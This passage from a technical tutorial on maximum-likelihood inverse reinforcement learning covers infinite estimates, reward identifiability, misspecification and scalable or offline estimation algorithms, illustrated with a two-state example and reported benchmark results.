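| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 11.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 |

An adversarial imitation method did best on the hopping robot, with a score of 3,536. The results suggest that limiting changes in the reward helps in practice, especially on the harder tasks. They do not test the theorem, because PIRO drops the constant the proof depends on and plans only approximately. The scores also measure reward earned, not whether the likelihood rose at every step.

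### When the best fit is infinite

A convex function may not have a minimum. For example, exp(−θ) decreases toward zero as θ grows but never reaches it. The likelihood can also approach a limit without reaching it, and one demonstration from the two-state process is enough to cause this.

In the move-first run, (A, move, B, stay, B), both actions are the best ones for an agent that likes B. Raising θ makes both more probable, whatever its current value:

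| θ | Joint probability of the two actions | Gradient of the log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.539 |
| 5 | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

Gradient descent increases θ without limit, but ever more slowly. If it stops when the gradient falls below 0.01, it returns θ = 5.4, and with a threshold of 0.001 it returns about 7.7. These values depend on the stopping rule, not on the strength of the demonstrator's preference. The data are consistent with a demonstrator who never makes a mistake, which the soft model can represent only with an infinite ratio of reward to temperature.

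The opening "stay" in the second demonstration prevents this. In general, the estimate is infinite if there is some direction in which the likelihood keeps rising however far θ moves.

Careful demonstrators cause this problem more often than careless ones. In the two-state process, the estimate is infinite whenever every recorded action is a "move" in A or a "stay" in B. With five runs per dataset, this happens in about 4 percent of datasets from a demonstrator with θ = 1 and 57 percent of those from one with θ = 3. With ten runs, it still happens in about a third of datasets from the demonstrator with θ = 3.

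The usual cure is regularization, which adds a penalty on large parameters to the negative log-likelihood. A common choice is θ²/(2s²), or the sum of such terms if there are several parameters. In Bayesian terms, this represents a prior belief that θ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The minimum of the combined objective is the most probable θ given both the prior and the data. It is always finite, because the penalty eventually grows faster than the likelihood can improve:

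| Data | No prior | s = 10 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move-first run only | infinite | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| Both runs | 1.16 | 1.15 | 0.50 |

The move-first run alone shows that θ is probably positive, but the size of the estimate depends mostly on the prior parameter s. With both runs, a weak prior barely changes the estimate, but a strong one more than halves it. The prior matters less as data accumulate. With fifty copies of both runs and s = 1, the estimate is 1.13.

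The penalty also adds a curvature of 1/s² in every direction, which gives a convex objective a single minimum. A strong enough penalty can make the objective convex even when the likelihood term is not, but it may move the estimate far from the values the data support. Penalizing the absolute value of each parameter instead tends to set some weights to exactly zero, which helps when most features are irrelevant.

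Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid infinite estimates by restricting θ to a ball. For the move-first run, the estimate would then lie on the edge of the ball, so the chosen radius would determine the answer. PIRO's penalty does not prevent infinite estimates. Chen and colleagues suggest that it implicitly discourages large rewards, but the penalty measures the distance from the previous reward, not from zero, so many small increases can still add up without limit.

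## Is the best-fitting reward the demonstrator's reward?

Even with unlimited demonstrations and a perfect optimizer, the fitted reward can differ from the demonstrator's for two reasons. First, several rewards may produce exactly the same behaviour, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Second, the demonstrator may not choose in the way the soft model assumes, in which case fitting adjusts the reward to explain behaviour caused by a mistake or a false belief.

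### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Take any function Φ of the state, a "potential", and change the reward to

r'(s, a) = r(s) + Φ(s) − Σs' T(s' | s, a) · Φnext(s').

The agent now receives the potential of its current state and pays the expected potential of the next one. In the last state there is no next state to pay for, so the soft value simply rises by Φ. If the soft values one step later have also risen by Φnext, two lines give the result for the current step:

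Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s) − Σs' T(s' | s, a) · Φnext(s') + Σs' T(s' | s, a) · Φnext(s') = Q(s, a) + Φ(s)

V'(s) = log Σa exp(Q(s, a) + Φ(s)) = V(s) + Φ(s)

The policy is exp(Q − V), so Φ cancels and every action keeps its probability. (With a discount factor γ, the subtracted term in r' gains a factor of γ, and the proof is the same.) In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described this change of reward as potential-based shaping.

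In the two-state process with θ = 1, let Φ be −1 in B and 0 in A. The new reward is then 0.8 for each attempt to move out of A, 1 for each decision to stay in B, and 0 otherwise. The original reward is for being in B, while the new one is for certain actions regardless of where they lead, but agents with either reward behave identically.

It stops being identical when the environment changes. As Rawat and Rust point out, rewards that are equivalent under one transition model generally predict different behaviour under another. Suppose "move" from A starts to succeed only 10 percent of the time. The table gives the probability that the agent attempts the move at each decision. Its third reward is log π(a | s), the logarithm of the original policy itself:

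| Reward | 80% success, first decision | 80% success, second decision | 10% success, first decision | 10% success, second decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per time step in B | 0.714 | 0.690 | 0.539 | 0.525 |
| Payment for actions | 0.714 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.690 |
| log π(a \| s) | 0.714 | 0.690 | 0.714 | 0.690 |

With log π as the reward, every soft value is zero, so the agent behaves the same way under any transition model, as a cloned policy would.

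### One reward for each value function

Shaping is the only source of this ambiguity. If two rewards give the same policy, then Q − V is the same for both. Writing out Q and rearranging shows that the rewards differ by a shaping term whose potential is the difference between their soft values. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use this to describe every reward that leads to a given policy. One can choose any function V as the soft value, and exactly one reward goes with it:

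r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − Σs' T(s' | s, a) · Vnext(s').

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to continuous states and actions. They add that the reward can also take any value in situations the agent never reaches.

If the reward in the two-state process may depend on the time, the state and the action, it has eight unknown numbers: two for each of the three decision points and two for the last state. The policy consists of only three probabilities, so five numbers remain undetermined. These are the soft values, which the observer can choose freely.

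Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the difference in value between two policies is the same for all equivalent rewards. Shaping adds the same amount, the average potential of the starting state, to the value of every policy, so it cancels when one value is subtracted from another. For θ = 1, an agent that always moves out of A and stays in B collects 1.76 more on average than one that never leaves A. Using log π as the reward gives values of −0.66 and −2.42, which also differ by 1.76. An analyst can use the same reasoning to predict how the agent would respond if one of its options disappeared, but not if the transition model or the discount factor changes.

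### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually remove the ambiguity with an anchor action, an action in each state whose reward they claim to know already. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that this is enough to recover the whole reward. Kang gives a short proof, here for an anchor with reward zero. Write a* for the anchor. Its action value is Q(s, a*) = V(s) + log π(a* | s), and because its reward is zero, it is also the expected soft value of the next state. Setting the two equal gives

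V(s) = −log π(a* | s) + Σs' T(s' | s, a*) · Vnext(s').

Everything on the right except Vnext is known from the policy and the transition model, so we can solve for V backwards from the end, or as a fixed point if the horizon is infinite. Substituting V into Cao and colleagues' formula then gives the reward of every other action.

Kang calls the anchor a normalization and not a restriction, since any policy can be reproduced by some anchored reward. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor leaves the fit perfect but makes the reward wrong. Both descriptions are accurate. In the two-state process, suppose the true agent earns 1 per time step in B, but the observer assumes that "stay" is worth 0 in both states and that the last state is worth 0. The method then fits the original behaviour exactly, with a reward of 1.6 for attempting to leave A at the first decision,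 0.8 at the second, and −1 for leaving B. But if the success rate falls to 10 percent, this reward predicts that the agent will attempt the first move 82 percent of the time, up from 71 percent, when the true figure is 54 percent.

An anchor is more credible when one option actually ends the interaction. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read fiction in paid instalments. A reader can always quit, and the study sets the reward of quitting to zero. Van der Laan and colleagues allow a weaker assumption, that the analyst knows only the average reward of some reference policy in each state, perhaps from a separate dataset of recorded rewards.

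### Restricted rewards and the directions no data can determine

Machine learning researchers more often limit the form of the reward. The reward in the running example has one parameter, θ, and no shaping term has the form "θ for each time step in B", so enough data determine θ.

Adding a parameter can make the reward ambiguous again. Suppose the agent also earns α for each time step in A. Every run lasts three time steps, so raising both α and θ by 1 adds 3 to the total of every run, and the agent's choices depend only on θ − α. Every pair with θ − α = 1.16 is a best fit to the two recorded demonstrations. Gradient descent ends at α = −0.58 and θ = 0.58 if it starts from α = θ = 0, and at α = 4.42 and θ = 5.58 if it starts from α = θ = 5.

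The curvature of the feature-matching objective reveals such directions. At θ = 1 and α = 0, its matrix of second derivatives is

| | α | θ |
|---|---|---|
| **α** | 0.353 | −0.353 |
| **θ** | −0.353 | 0.353 |

Multiplying this matrix by the direction (1, 1) gives zero, so the objective is flat in that direction. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the flat directions (the null space of the matrix) are exactly the parameter changes that leave the trajectory distribution unchanged. The curvature in any direction is the expected sum of squared feature advantages, so it is zero only if the change favours no action over another in any state the agent can reach. They also prove that the flat directions are the same at every θ. An analyst can therefore compute the matrix at θ = 0, before collecting any demonstrations, to find which parameters the data will never determine.

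Another common restriction is that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. Kang states that this is enough to determine the reward up to a constant when only constant potentials produce a shaping term that depends on the state alone. An infinite-horizon version of the two-state process meets this condition because "stay" and "move" lead from A to different states, so a potential that differed between A and B would make the shaping term depend on the action. The condition fails if the state includes something the agent can't influence, such as the weather. For example, we can't infer whether a driver likes sunshine from a record of their driving, even if it shows how they respond to rain.

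### Watching the agent in more than one environment

Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the same agent act under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates what "sufficiently different" means. The reward remains ambiguous if the same change to it is non-trivial shaping in both environments.

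In the two-state process, observing the agent at success rates of both 80 and 10 percent would determine all eight numbers up to one constant for each time step. The table of three equivalent rewards suggests why, since rewards that agree at 80 percent disagree at 10. The agent must know that the success rate has changed and keep the same preferences, and few datasets include such an experiment. Gleave and Toyer note that asking people to compare outcomes can also avoid the ambiguity, but it requires more mental effort from them.

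### Scale and temperature

Demonstrations determine only the ratio of reward to temperature, and neither an anchor nor a second environment changes that. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the effect of assuming the wrong temperature. If the demonstrator is half as random as the observer assumes, the fitted reward is twice the true one.

This is harmless for a robot that maximizes the fitted reward, since doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. But it does affect comparisons between people. If one driver's fitted weight on safety is 2 and another's is 1, the first may care more about safety or may just drive more consistently. Ratios of one driver's weights, such as safety to speed, don't have this problem.

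The method works only if the demonstrator's actions are somewhat random. A strictly optimal agent in the two-state process behaves the same way for every positive θ, so its actions show the sign of θ but not its size. How often a soft agent makes worse choices shows how much worse they are. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* excludes strictly optimal experts for this reason.

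### What the fit means when the model is wrong

Real demonstrators are not exactly softly optimal. As the number of demonstrations grows, the average log-likelihood approaches its expectation under the demonstrator's own behaviour. Let P be the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories and Pθ the model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

D(P, Pθ) = E[log P(trajectory) − log Pθ(trajectory)],

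where the average is over the demonstrator's trajectories. The term with log P does not depend on θ, so maximizing the expected log-likelihood is the same as minimizing the divergence. Maximum likelihood thus converges to the softly optimal agent that best predicts the demonstrator. Nothing in this argument makes that agent's reward the demonstrator's.

Suppose a demonstrator has θ = 2 but believes that "move" from A works one time in ten, when it actually works four times in five. The best-fitting soft agent, which the observer assumes to have correct beliefs, has θ = 0.69:

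| Choice | Demonstrator | Best fit | Demonstrator after learning the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "move" in A, first decision | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| "move" in A, second decision | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| "stay" in B | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The false belief leads the observer to underestimate θ by a factor of almost three.

With enough data, the observer could notice that the choices in the two states imply different values of θ. Staying in B 88 percent of the time implies θ = 2, while moving out of A 55 percent of the time at the second decision implies θ = 0.25. Because moves out of B always work, the observer could take θ = 2 from the choices there, then use the choices in A to infer that the demonstrator believes moves out of A succeed 10 percent of the time. In a real case described by Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues (2025) treated the reward as known, assuming that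 professional tennis players serve to win the game, and used the serves to infer what the players believed about their chances.

A more flexible reward would have hidden the problem. A reward with a separate number for each action and time fits perfectly, but the demonstrator then appears to dislike attempting the move, by 2.3 at the first decision and 1.4 at the second. Limiting the reward therefore reduces the ambiguity from shaping and makes errors in the behavioural model visible.

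### How wrong the inferred reward can be

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for the error in the reward to stay below a given threshold, and concludes that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Rare actions show how this can happen. A soft model infers the gap between two action values from the log odds of choosing one over the other. If a demonstrator avoids one hazard 99.9 percent of the time and another 99.99 percent, the inferred gaps are 6.9 and 9.2, so the second hazard seems a third worse. Yet the behaviour differs in fewer than one decision in a thousand, which a slight difference in attention could explain.

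Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), compares the common models of the demonstrator by a more lenient standard, under which the inferred reward only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true one. By this standard, the strictly optimal model is not robust to any misspecification. The softmax over ordinary optimal values is robust to many kinds, and maximum causal entropy, the softly optimal model, is somewhere in between.

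The two rooms from the comparison of planning rules show how the soft model can fail this test. The left room has one exit, worth 0, and the right room has two, worth 0 and −1. Suppose the demonstrator uses the softmax over ordinary optimal values and gets an extra 0.1 for entering the right room, so it enters that room 52.5 percent of the time. The soft model adds 0.31 to the right room's value for its additional exit. To match the 52.5 percent frequency, the fitted reward for entering the right room must therefore be 0.21 lower than the reward for entering the left. A robot that maximizes this fitted reward goes left, although the demonstrator prefers the right. The robot loses only 0.1 per run here, but more demonstrations would not correct the mistake.

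*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reaches a more optimistic conclusion. If the expert is softly optimal for a reward close to the true one, the learned reward transfers to new environments as well as the expert's own reward would, apart from the usual sampling error. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because theirs allows any small change in behaviour, including changes that only a very different reward could explain, whereas this one assumes that a nearby reward explains the behaviour. That assumption covers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal, but not the one with false beliefs about "move".

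For people, the optimistic assumption is doubtful. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) points out that inverse reinforcement learning assumes optimal behaviour, plus noise, under the true dynamics, while a large literature documents systematic departures from rational choice. It instead estimates the biases from behaviour. It also cites a 2019 finding by Carroll and colleagues that agents trained without a model of human biases do poorly with people, especially in cooperative tasks. This evidence is indirect because those agents learned by playing with copies of themselves, not from an inferred reward. Researchers can't observe a person's true reward, so studies of people have to test predictions instead.

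### Why transfer is the harder test

A wrong reward can still be useful in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded. With a linear reward and unlimited data, the best-fitting agent has the same expected feature counts as the demonstrator, even if the model is wrong. In the example of the pessimistic demonstrator, both spend an average of 1.11 time steps in B. The fitted policy's divergence from the demonstrator's is 0.076 per run, so it gives the demonstrator's runs about 7 percent less probability, in geometric average, than the true policy does. That may be good enough for someone who only wants to predict this demonstrator or imitate it in the same environment.

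A new environment removes this protection, because the data no longer constrain the prediction. If the demonstrator learns that the move usually works, it attempts the first move 87 percent of the time, while the fitted model still predicts 65 percent. A robot acting on the demonstrator's behalf can also choose badly in a new environment. In the original one, the same plan is optimal for every positive θ, so the underestimate does no harm. But suppose there is a penalty of 1 for attempting to leave A at the second decision. The move gains 0.8θ on average before the penalty, which is 1.6 under the demonstrator's reward and 0.55 under the fitted one. Because 0.55 is less than the penalty, the robot stays in A, and the demonstrator loses 0.6 on average.

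Fu and colleagues tested reward transfer on simulated robots in 2018. Rawat and Rust recount that when Fu's team disabled two legs of a four-legged robot, an imitation method whose implied reward depends on the training dynamics failed completely. The team's method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, separates the reward from a learned potential. With that reward, the robot developed a new crawling gait.

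Kang explains how far that success should generalize. Even at its optimum, the adversarial method determines only log π, the same reward under which predicted behavior is the same in every environment. Recovering a transferable reward from log π requires a reward that depends only on the state, deterministic dynamics, enough connections between states, and training that reaches the exact optimum. If any condition fails, shaping again leaves the reward ambiguous.

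## What if planning is too costly or the transition model is unknown?

Full observation removes the need to infer what the demonstrator did, but every gradient step still requires planning, which takes more computation as the number of states grows. Dividing each of d continuous state variables into 100 intervals produces a grid of 100^d cells, which is 10,000 cells for one position and one velocity, and a trillion for three of each. Kang lists several approximations that make somewhat larger problems feasible, but none changes this exponential growth.

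Planning also requires the transition model. The rules of a board game specify it, but it is unknown for freeway traffic or the course of an illness.

### The nested fixed point

Rust's 1987 study of bus engines used this double loop under the name "nested fixed-point algorithm". The outer loop searches over θ. For each candidate, the inner loop iterates the soft value equations until they converge, and the outer loop then evaluates the likelihood. Apart from the infinite horizon, this is the maximum-likelihood algorithm described earlier. The inner loop is slow when the discount factor is close to 1. Reducing the error to 1 percent of its initial value takes about 460 iterations with a discount factor of 0.99, roughly ten times as many as with 0.9.

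Su and Judd (2012) removed the nesting by optimizing θ and all the soft values together, with the soft value equations as constraints. The equations then have to hold only at the end, so the optimizer doesn't spend time solving them exactly for poor guesses of θ. But the number of unknowns still grows with the grid, and the method still needs the transition model.

Another option is to merge states. In *A Data-Driven State Aggregation Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Geng, Nassif and Manzanares (2023) first estimate the action values with a separate method, then group states with similar action values and run Rust's algorithm on the groups. In a simulated version of the bus problem, the mean squared error of the reward parameters was 0.199 without grouping, 0.014 with 10 groups and 0.001 with 100. Grouping states by their raw values, as many analysts do, gave 1.569 with 10 groups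 and 0.003 with 100. Merging can improve speed, and it can also improve accuracy because each group contains more data than a single state. But it introduces a bias that more data cannot remove. In the paper's bound, the number of groups needed to keep this bias small grows exponentially with the number of actions.

### Reading values off observed choices

Hotz and Miller (1993) noticed that the demonstrator has already solved the planning problem, so its choice frequencies contain information about the values. Since π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), the soft value equals Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) for every action. Averaging this over the observed choice frequencies π̂ gives

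V(s) = Σa π̂(a | s) · [Q(s, a) − log π̂(a | s)].

This is the value of following π̂, including its entropy. For a reward that is linear in the features, it equals θ times the expected feature count under π̂, plus the expected entropy. Neither the feature count nor the entropy depends on θ, so the analyst can compute both once and then evaluate any θ without planning again.

Suppose a demonstrator with θ = 1 has produced so many runs of the two-state process that the frequencies are exact. At the second decision, the formula gives values of 0.552θ + 0.619 for A and 1.731θ + 0.582 for B. At the first decision, "move" is therefore worth 0.943θ − 0.030 more than "stay". At θ = 1 this difference is 0.914, the same as planning would give. At θ = 2 it is 1.857, while planning again would give 1.874. The approximation is most accurate near the true θ, where accuracy matters most.

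With little data, the frequencies are poor estimates of the policy. The frequencies in the two recorded runs, which cloning also copies, give a best fit of θ = 1.13 instead of 1.16. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) refine the estimate by computing the policy for the fitted θ, using it in place of the frequencies, and fitting again. One such round gives 1.16 here. Sanghvi and colleagues report that this procedure, called nested pseudo-likelihood, usually needs fewer than ten rounds and converges to Rust's estimate if the first policy is close enough to the optimal one.

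Sanghvi and colleagues measured the savings on the grid worlds described earlier and on Mountain Car, a standard control problem that they divided into 10,000 states. The table gives training times in seconds:

| Problem | Planning at every step | Nested pseudo-likelihood | Choice frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 grid | 32 | 4 | 2 |
| 64 × 64 grid | 10,699 | 341 | 104 |
| Mountain Car | 4,196 | 589 | 194 |

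The speed-up grew from 13-fold on the small grid to 103-fold on the large one. However, in a world with three features (path, obstacle and goal), the full method did well with a few demonstrations, while both shortcuts needed more. A few demonstrations are enough to learn that the demonstrator avoids obstacles, but not to estimate how often it chooses each action in each state. In Mountain Car, every state had its own feature, so the full method lost this advantage, and all the methods needed about 400 demonstrations to do well.

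### One policy improvement per reward step

Zeng and colleagues keep the planning problem but stop solving it completely. Their single-loop algorithm carries a policy along with θ and repeats three steps:

1. **Improve the policy once.** Compute the soft action values of the current policy under the current reward, and make the new policy proportional to their exponentials.
2. **Estimate the gradient.** Draw one demonstration and one run of the new policy, and subtract the second run's total reward gradient from the first's.
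3. **Update θ** with a small step.

For the two recorded runs, θ starts at 0 and the policy is a coin flip. The feature difference is 1.5 − 0.84 = 0.66, so a step of size 1 sets θ to 0.66. A full planning step would then give "move" a probability of 0.645 at the first decision. The single improvement gives 0.641, because it uses the next state's value under the coin-flipping policy. The lag is small as long as θ changes slowly compared with the policy.

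The convergence proof relies on this. For K iterations, the step size is proportional to 1/√K, and both the average gap between the current and the optimal log-policy and the average squared gradient shrink at least as fast as 1/√K. The theorem assumes exact action values, smooth rewards with bounded gradients, and a process whose state distribution quickly becomes nearly independent of the starting state. With non-linear rewards, it guarantees convergence only to a stationary point. With finite data, the gradient is that of feature matching.

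In 2022, Zeng and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated robots with one demonstration per task, averaging over six training runs. Besides behavioural cloning, they compared it with f-IRL, which learns a reward by matching how often the expert visits each state:

| Task | Cloning | f-IRL | Single loop, reward on states | Single loop, reward on states and actions | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
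| Half-cheetah | −2 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

The better of the two single-loop versions beat f-IRL on every task by 1 to 9 percent, but neither version led on every task. The lead was larger in a transfer test, where a reward learned on a four-legged robot was used to train a robot with disabled legs. Training with the single-loop reward gave a score of 188, compared with 156 for f-IRL's reward and 320 for the true reward. IQ-Learn, which learns action values first and derives the reward from them, scored −1.

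The algorithm does not need a table of transition probabilities, but it must be able to run its current policy in the environment or a simulator. Zeng and colleagues describe this need for online training as a limitation.

### Learning the action values by trial

Jain, Doshi and Banerjee (2019), in *Model-Free IRL Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, apply the same idea to MLIRL, the algorithm that plans with Boltzmann-weighted averages. They replace its planning step with Q-learning, which updates an action value after each observed step and uses the next state that occurred instead of an average over all possible ones. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over the next actions, which has kinks. Their "Q-averaging" takes the plain average instead:

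Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r(s, a) + (γ/|A|) · Σa' Q(s', a')].

Here α is the learning rate and |A| is the number of actions. The gradient of Q follows the same rule, with features in place of rewards and gradients in place of values, so the learner updates Q and its gradient together. Q-averaging always has a single fixed point. A second version, "Q-softmax", weights the next actions by their Boltzmann probabilities and has the same convergence problem as MLIRL's averaging rule.

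Q-averaging makes a strange assumption about the demonstrator, who chooses sensibly now but expects to act at random from then on. In the two-state process, this lowers the advantage of "move" at the first decision from 0.914 to 0.88 at θ = 1 and raises the best fit to the two recorded runs from 1.16 to 1.25. Over longer horizons the error can be much larger, because an agent that expects to wander at random has little reason to head for a distant goal.

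Jain and colleagues tested both versions on a 5 × 5 grid, with and without a 10 percent chance of slipping sideways, and on recordings of cars merging onto a congested freeway. They report likelihoods that matched and often exceeded those of MLIRL, which was given the true transition model on the grid. Q-averaging was the better of the two versions. On the grid, they removed repeated demonstrations before fitting, which left 12 of 20 for the grid without slipping and 14 of 20 for the grid with it. Maximum likelihood uses the frequency of each choice as evidence of how strongly the demonstrator prefers it, so removing repeats discards part of that evidence.

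### Estimating the transition model from the same records

Sometimes the analyst has only the recordings and cannot interact with the environment. Fully observed demonstrations include every next state, so the analyst can estimate the transition model T by counting how often each state followed each state-action pair.

In the two recorded runs, the agent tried to move out of A twice and succeeded both times, so counting gives a success rate of 1 instead of 0.8. The best fit then falls from 1.16 to 1.10, because a smaller reward is enough to explain attempting a move that always works. If the last move had failed, counting would have given a success rate of 0.5, and the best fit would have been 1.48. Estimating the transition model from the same runs therefore makes the maximum-likelihood estimate depend on whether that last move happened to succeed, which has no effect when the model is known.

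Neither run contains a "move" out of B, so counting gives no estimate of where it leads. The figures above use the entry from the true table. An analyst without the table would have to guess it, and planning would use the guess in every iteration.

Small errors in the estimated model can also accumulate. If the expected value of the next state is off by 0.01 at every step, the action values can be off by almost 1 when γ = 0.99. Errors are seldom small in continuous state spaces. Kang notes that standard non-parametric estimates of T have an error of order N^(−c/d) for N recorded transitions, where d is the number of dimensions and c depends on how smooth T is. With c = 2, halving the error takes about three times as much data in three dimensions and 64 times as much in twelve. Using choice frequencies avoids repeated planning, but computing the expected counts still requires T, so in high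 dimensions the difficulty shifts from planning to estimating T from limited data.

In 2019, Adusumilli and Eckardt proposed using the recorded next states directly, as Q-learning does. One of their two methods approximates the values by a weighted sum of features and updates the weights after each transition. Kang shows with a small example that such updates can diverge. State 1 always leads to state 2, which leads to itself, and no state gives any reward. The approximation assigns state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w, so w = 0 is correct. But with γ = 0.99, each update at state 1 moves w toward a target of 1.98w, further from zero. Updates at state 2 move it back only weakly. If 99 percent of the data come from state 1, w grows without limit.

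### Penalizing what the data do not cover

Zeng, Li and colleagues extended the maximum-likelihood approach to fixed data in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023). They estimate a transition model T̂ and then assume an agent that plans in T̂ to maximize the expected total of

r(s, a; θ) + U(s, a) + entropy,

where U is a penalty on states and actions for which T̂ is unreliable. The outer loop fits θ as before. Kang describes the penalty as the method's one substantive new ingredient, since it stops planning from exploiting errors in parts of the model that no data support. The rest is close to Hotz and Miller's approach, including the need to estimate T. The error guarantee has one term that shrinks with more data and another for the error in T̂, and it assumes a linear structure that neural networks do not have.

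The penalty also changes what θ means. Suppose U is −1 for the unrecorded "move" out of B in the two-state process, and the rest of the model is correct. The θ that best fits the two runs falls from 1.16 to 0.97, because the penalty accounts for part of the demonstrator's decision to stay in B. If the demonstrator knew where that move leads, the lower estimate is biased.

*BiCQL-ML* does without both a transition model and an explicit policy. It alternates between fitting action values Q to the current reward and fitting the reward to Q. The likelihood of the recorded actions depends only on Q, so while Q is fixed its gradient with respect to θ is zero. The method therefore fits the reward by regression, to the target

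Q(s, a) − γ log Σa' exp Q(s', a').

If Q solved the soft value equations exactly, the average of this target would be the current reward, and the regression would change nothing. Any change comes from a penalty in the first step, taken from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed data. The penalty is the average of log Σa exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a) over the recorded actions. This equals their negative log-likelihood, so the method uses the likelihood in the step that fits Q.

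The convergence proof in *BiCQL-ML* assumes that each full round brings any two reward guesses closer together. Without the penalty, a round would return every reward unchanged, so the assumption would be false, and the paper does not show how large the penalty must be to make it true. In tests on four simulated robots with a single demonstration, the method did better than three imitation methods on three robots and slightly worse than one of them, ValueDICE, on the fourth, the half-cheetah. The tests evaluated the learned reward by training a new policy on it in the simulator, so they do not show how well the method would work without one. They also do not include the 2023 method that *BiCQL-ML* was meant to simplify.

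### Fitting action values with one known reward

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) also learn Q directly, but they combine the two requirements in a single objective. The likelihood of the recorded actions determines the differences between action values within each state. The remaining unknown is one overall level per state, and an anchor action with a known reward supplies it. As Kang presents the method, it minimizes the average of

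−log π(a | s) + 1[a = a*] · (r(s, a*) + γ E[V(s') | s, a*] − Q(s, a*))²,

where π and V are the softmax policy and soft value computed from Q, a* is the anchor, and 1[a = a*] is 1 for recorded anchor actions and 0 otherwise. No unknown reward appears in this expression, so there is nothing to plan for. Once Q is known, the reward of any action is Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s') | s, a].

The expected value E[V(s') | s, a*] is hard to estimate because each record contains only one next state. Using V at that state gives the right average, but it adds the variance of V(s'), multiplied by γ², to the average squared error. For example, with θ = 1 and no discounting, choosing "move" from A at the first decision in the two-state process leads to a state worth 2.313 with probability 0.8 and 1.171 with probability 0.2. The variance is 0.209, so the correct Q has an average squared error of 0.209 instead of zero.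 An algorithm that minimizes this error can reduce it by wrongly making the values of A and B more alike. Researchers call this the double-sampling problem because two independent next states for the same state and action would solve it, but recordings of real behaviour rarely contain both.

The correction uses a second function, ζ(s, a), trained by regression to predict V(s') from the state and action. When ζ equals the expected value of V(s'), its mean squared error is the variance of V(s'), so subtracting γ² times this error removes the bias. In the example, ζ would converge to 2.085 and the subtraction would remove the 0.209. The GLADIUS algorithm alternates one gradient step on ζ with one on Q. After training, ζ also provides the expected value needed to compute the rewards, so the method never estimates T. If the dynamics are deterministic, the variance is zero and the correction is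 unnecessary.

This avoids both nested planning and a transition model, but the fitted rewards are only as good as the reward assumed for the anchor. The convergence guarantee also requires that changes to the networks' weights can change their outputs in enough different ways, which holds for very wide networks near their initial weights.

### Correcting the bias from flexible estimates

Predicting the effect of a change may not require the reward, since log π is enough to compare policies under the same transition model. But it still requires estimates of π and of the values that depend on T, and flexible methods such as neural networks reduce noise but add some bias. Using their estimates in the formula for a policy's value carries this bias over, and ordinary confidence intervals don't account for it.

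van der Laan and colleagues add correction terms computed from the recorded transitions. For a fixed policy, one term averages the amount by which each transition violates the estimated value equation, giving more weight to states and actions that the policy would visit more often than the demonstrator did. Another corrects for errors in the estimated action probabilities, which matter twice here because their logarithms serve as the reward. After the correction, the remaining error depends on squares and products of the separate estimation errors. Two errors of 0.1 then contribute something of order 0.01.

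In simulations with two continuous state variables and four actions, the correction reduced the bias for a fixed policy from 0.082 to 0.014 with 10,000 runs. For an agent that adapts its policy to a new set of options, it reduced the size of the bias from 0.064 to 0.009. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value in 97 percent of the simulations for the fixed policy and 94 percent for the adapting agent. With 2,500 runs, these figures fell to 94 and 90 percent, so the intervals were somewhat too narrow in the smaller samples.

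van der Laan and colleagues also reanalysed two economic datasets. One was Hotz and Miller's data on contraception, covering 2,104 couples. If sterilization were unavailable, the model predicts almost no change in births: −0.006 in the discounted number per couple, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.006 at γ = 0.9. Most couples who would have chosen sterilization switch to temporary contraception instead. The other dataset covers 731 episodes of illness among employed people. Ruling out doctor's visits in the first three days would reduce the discounted number of visits by about 0.22 per episode.

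In both cases, removing an option raised the estimated value of the agent's policy, by 0.35 for the couples and 0.38 for the patients at γ = 0.9. People may not be better off, though, because the calculation counts only the reward that depends on recorded states and actions. If a patient sees a doctor because of a symptom missing from the data, the model treats that reason as a private shock, and the estimated value leaves it out.

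## Why does the method need every state and action to be seen?

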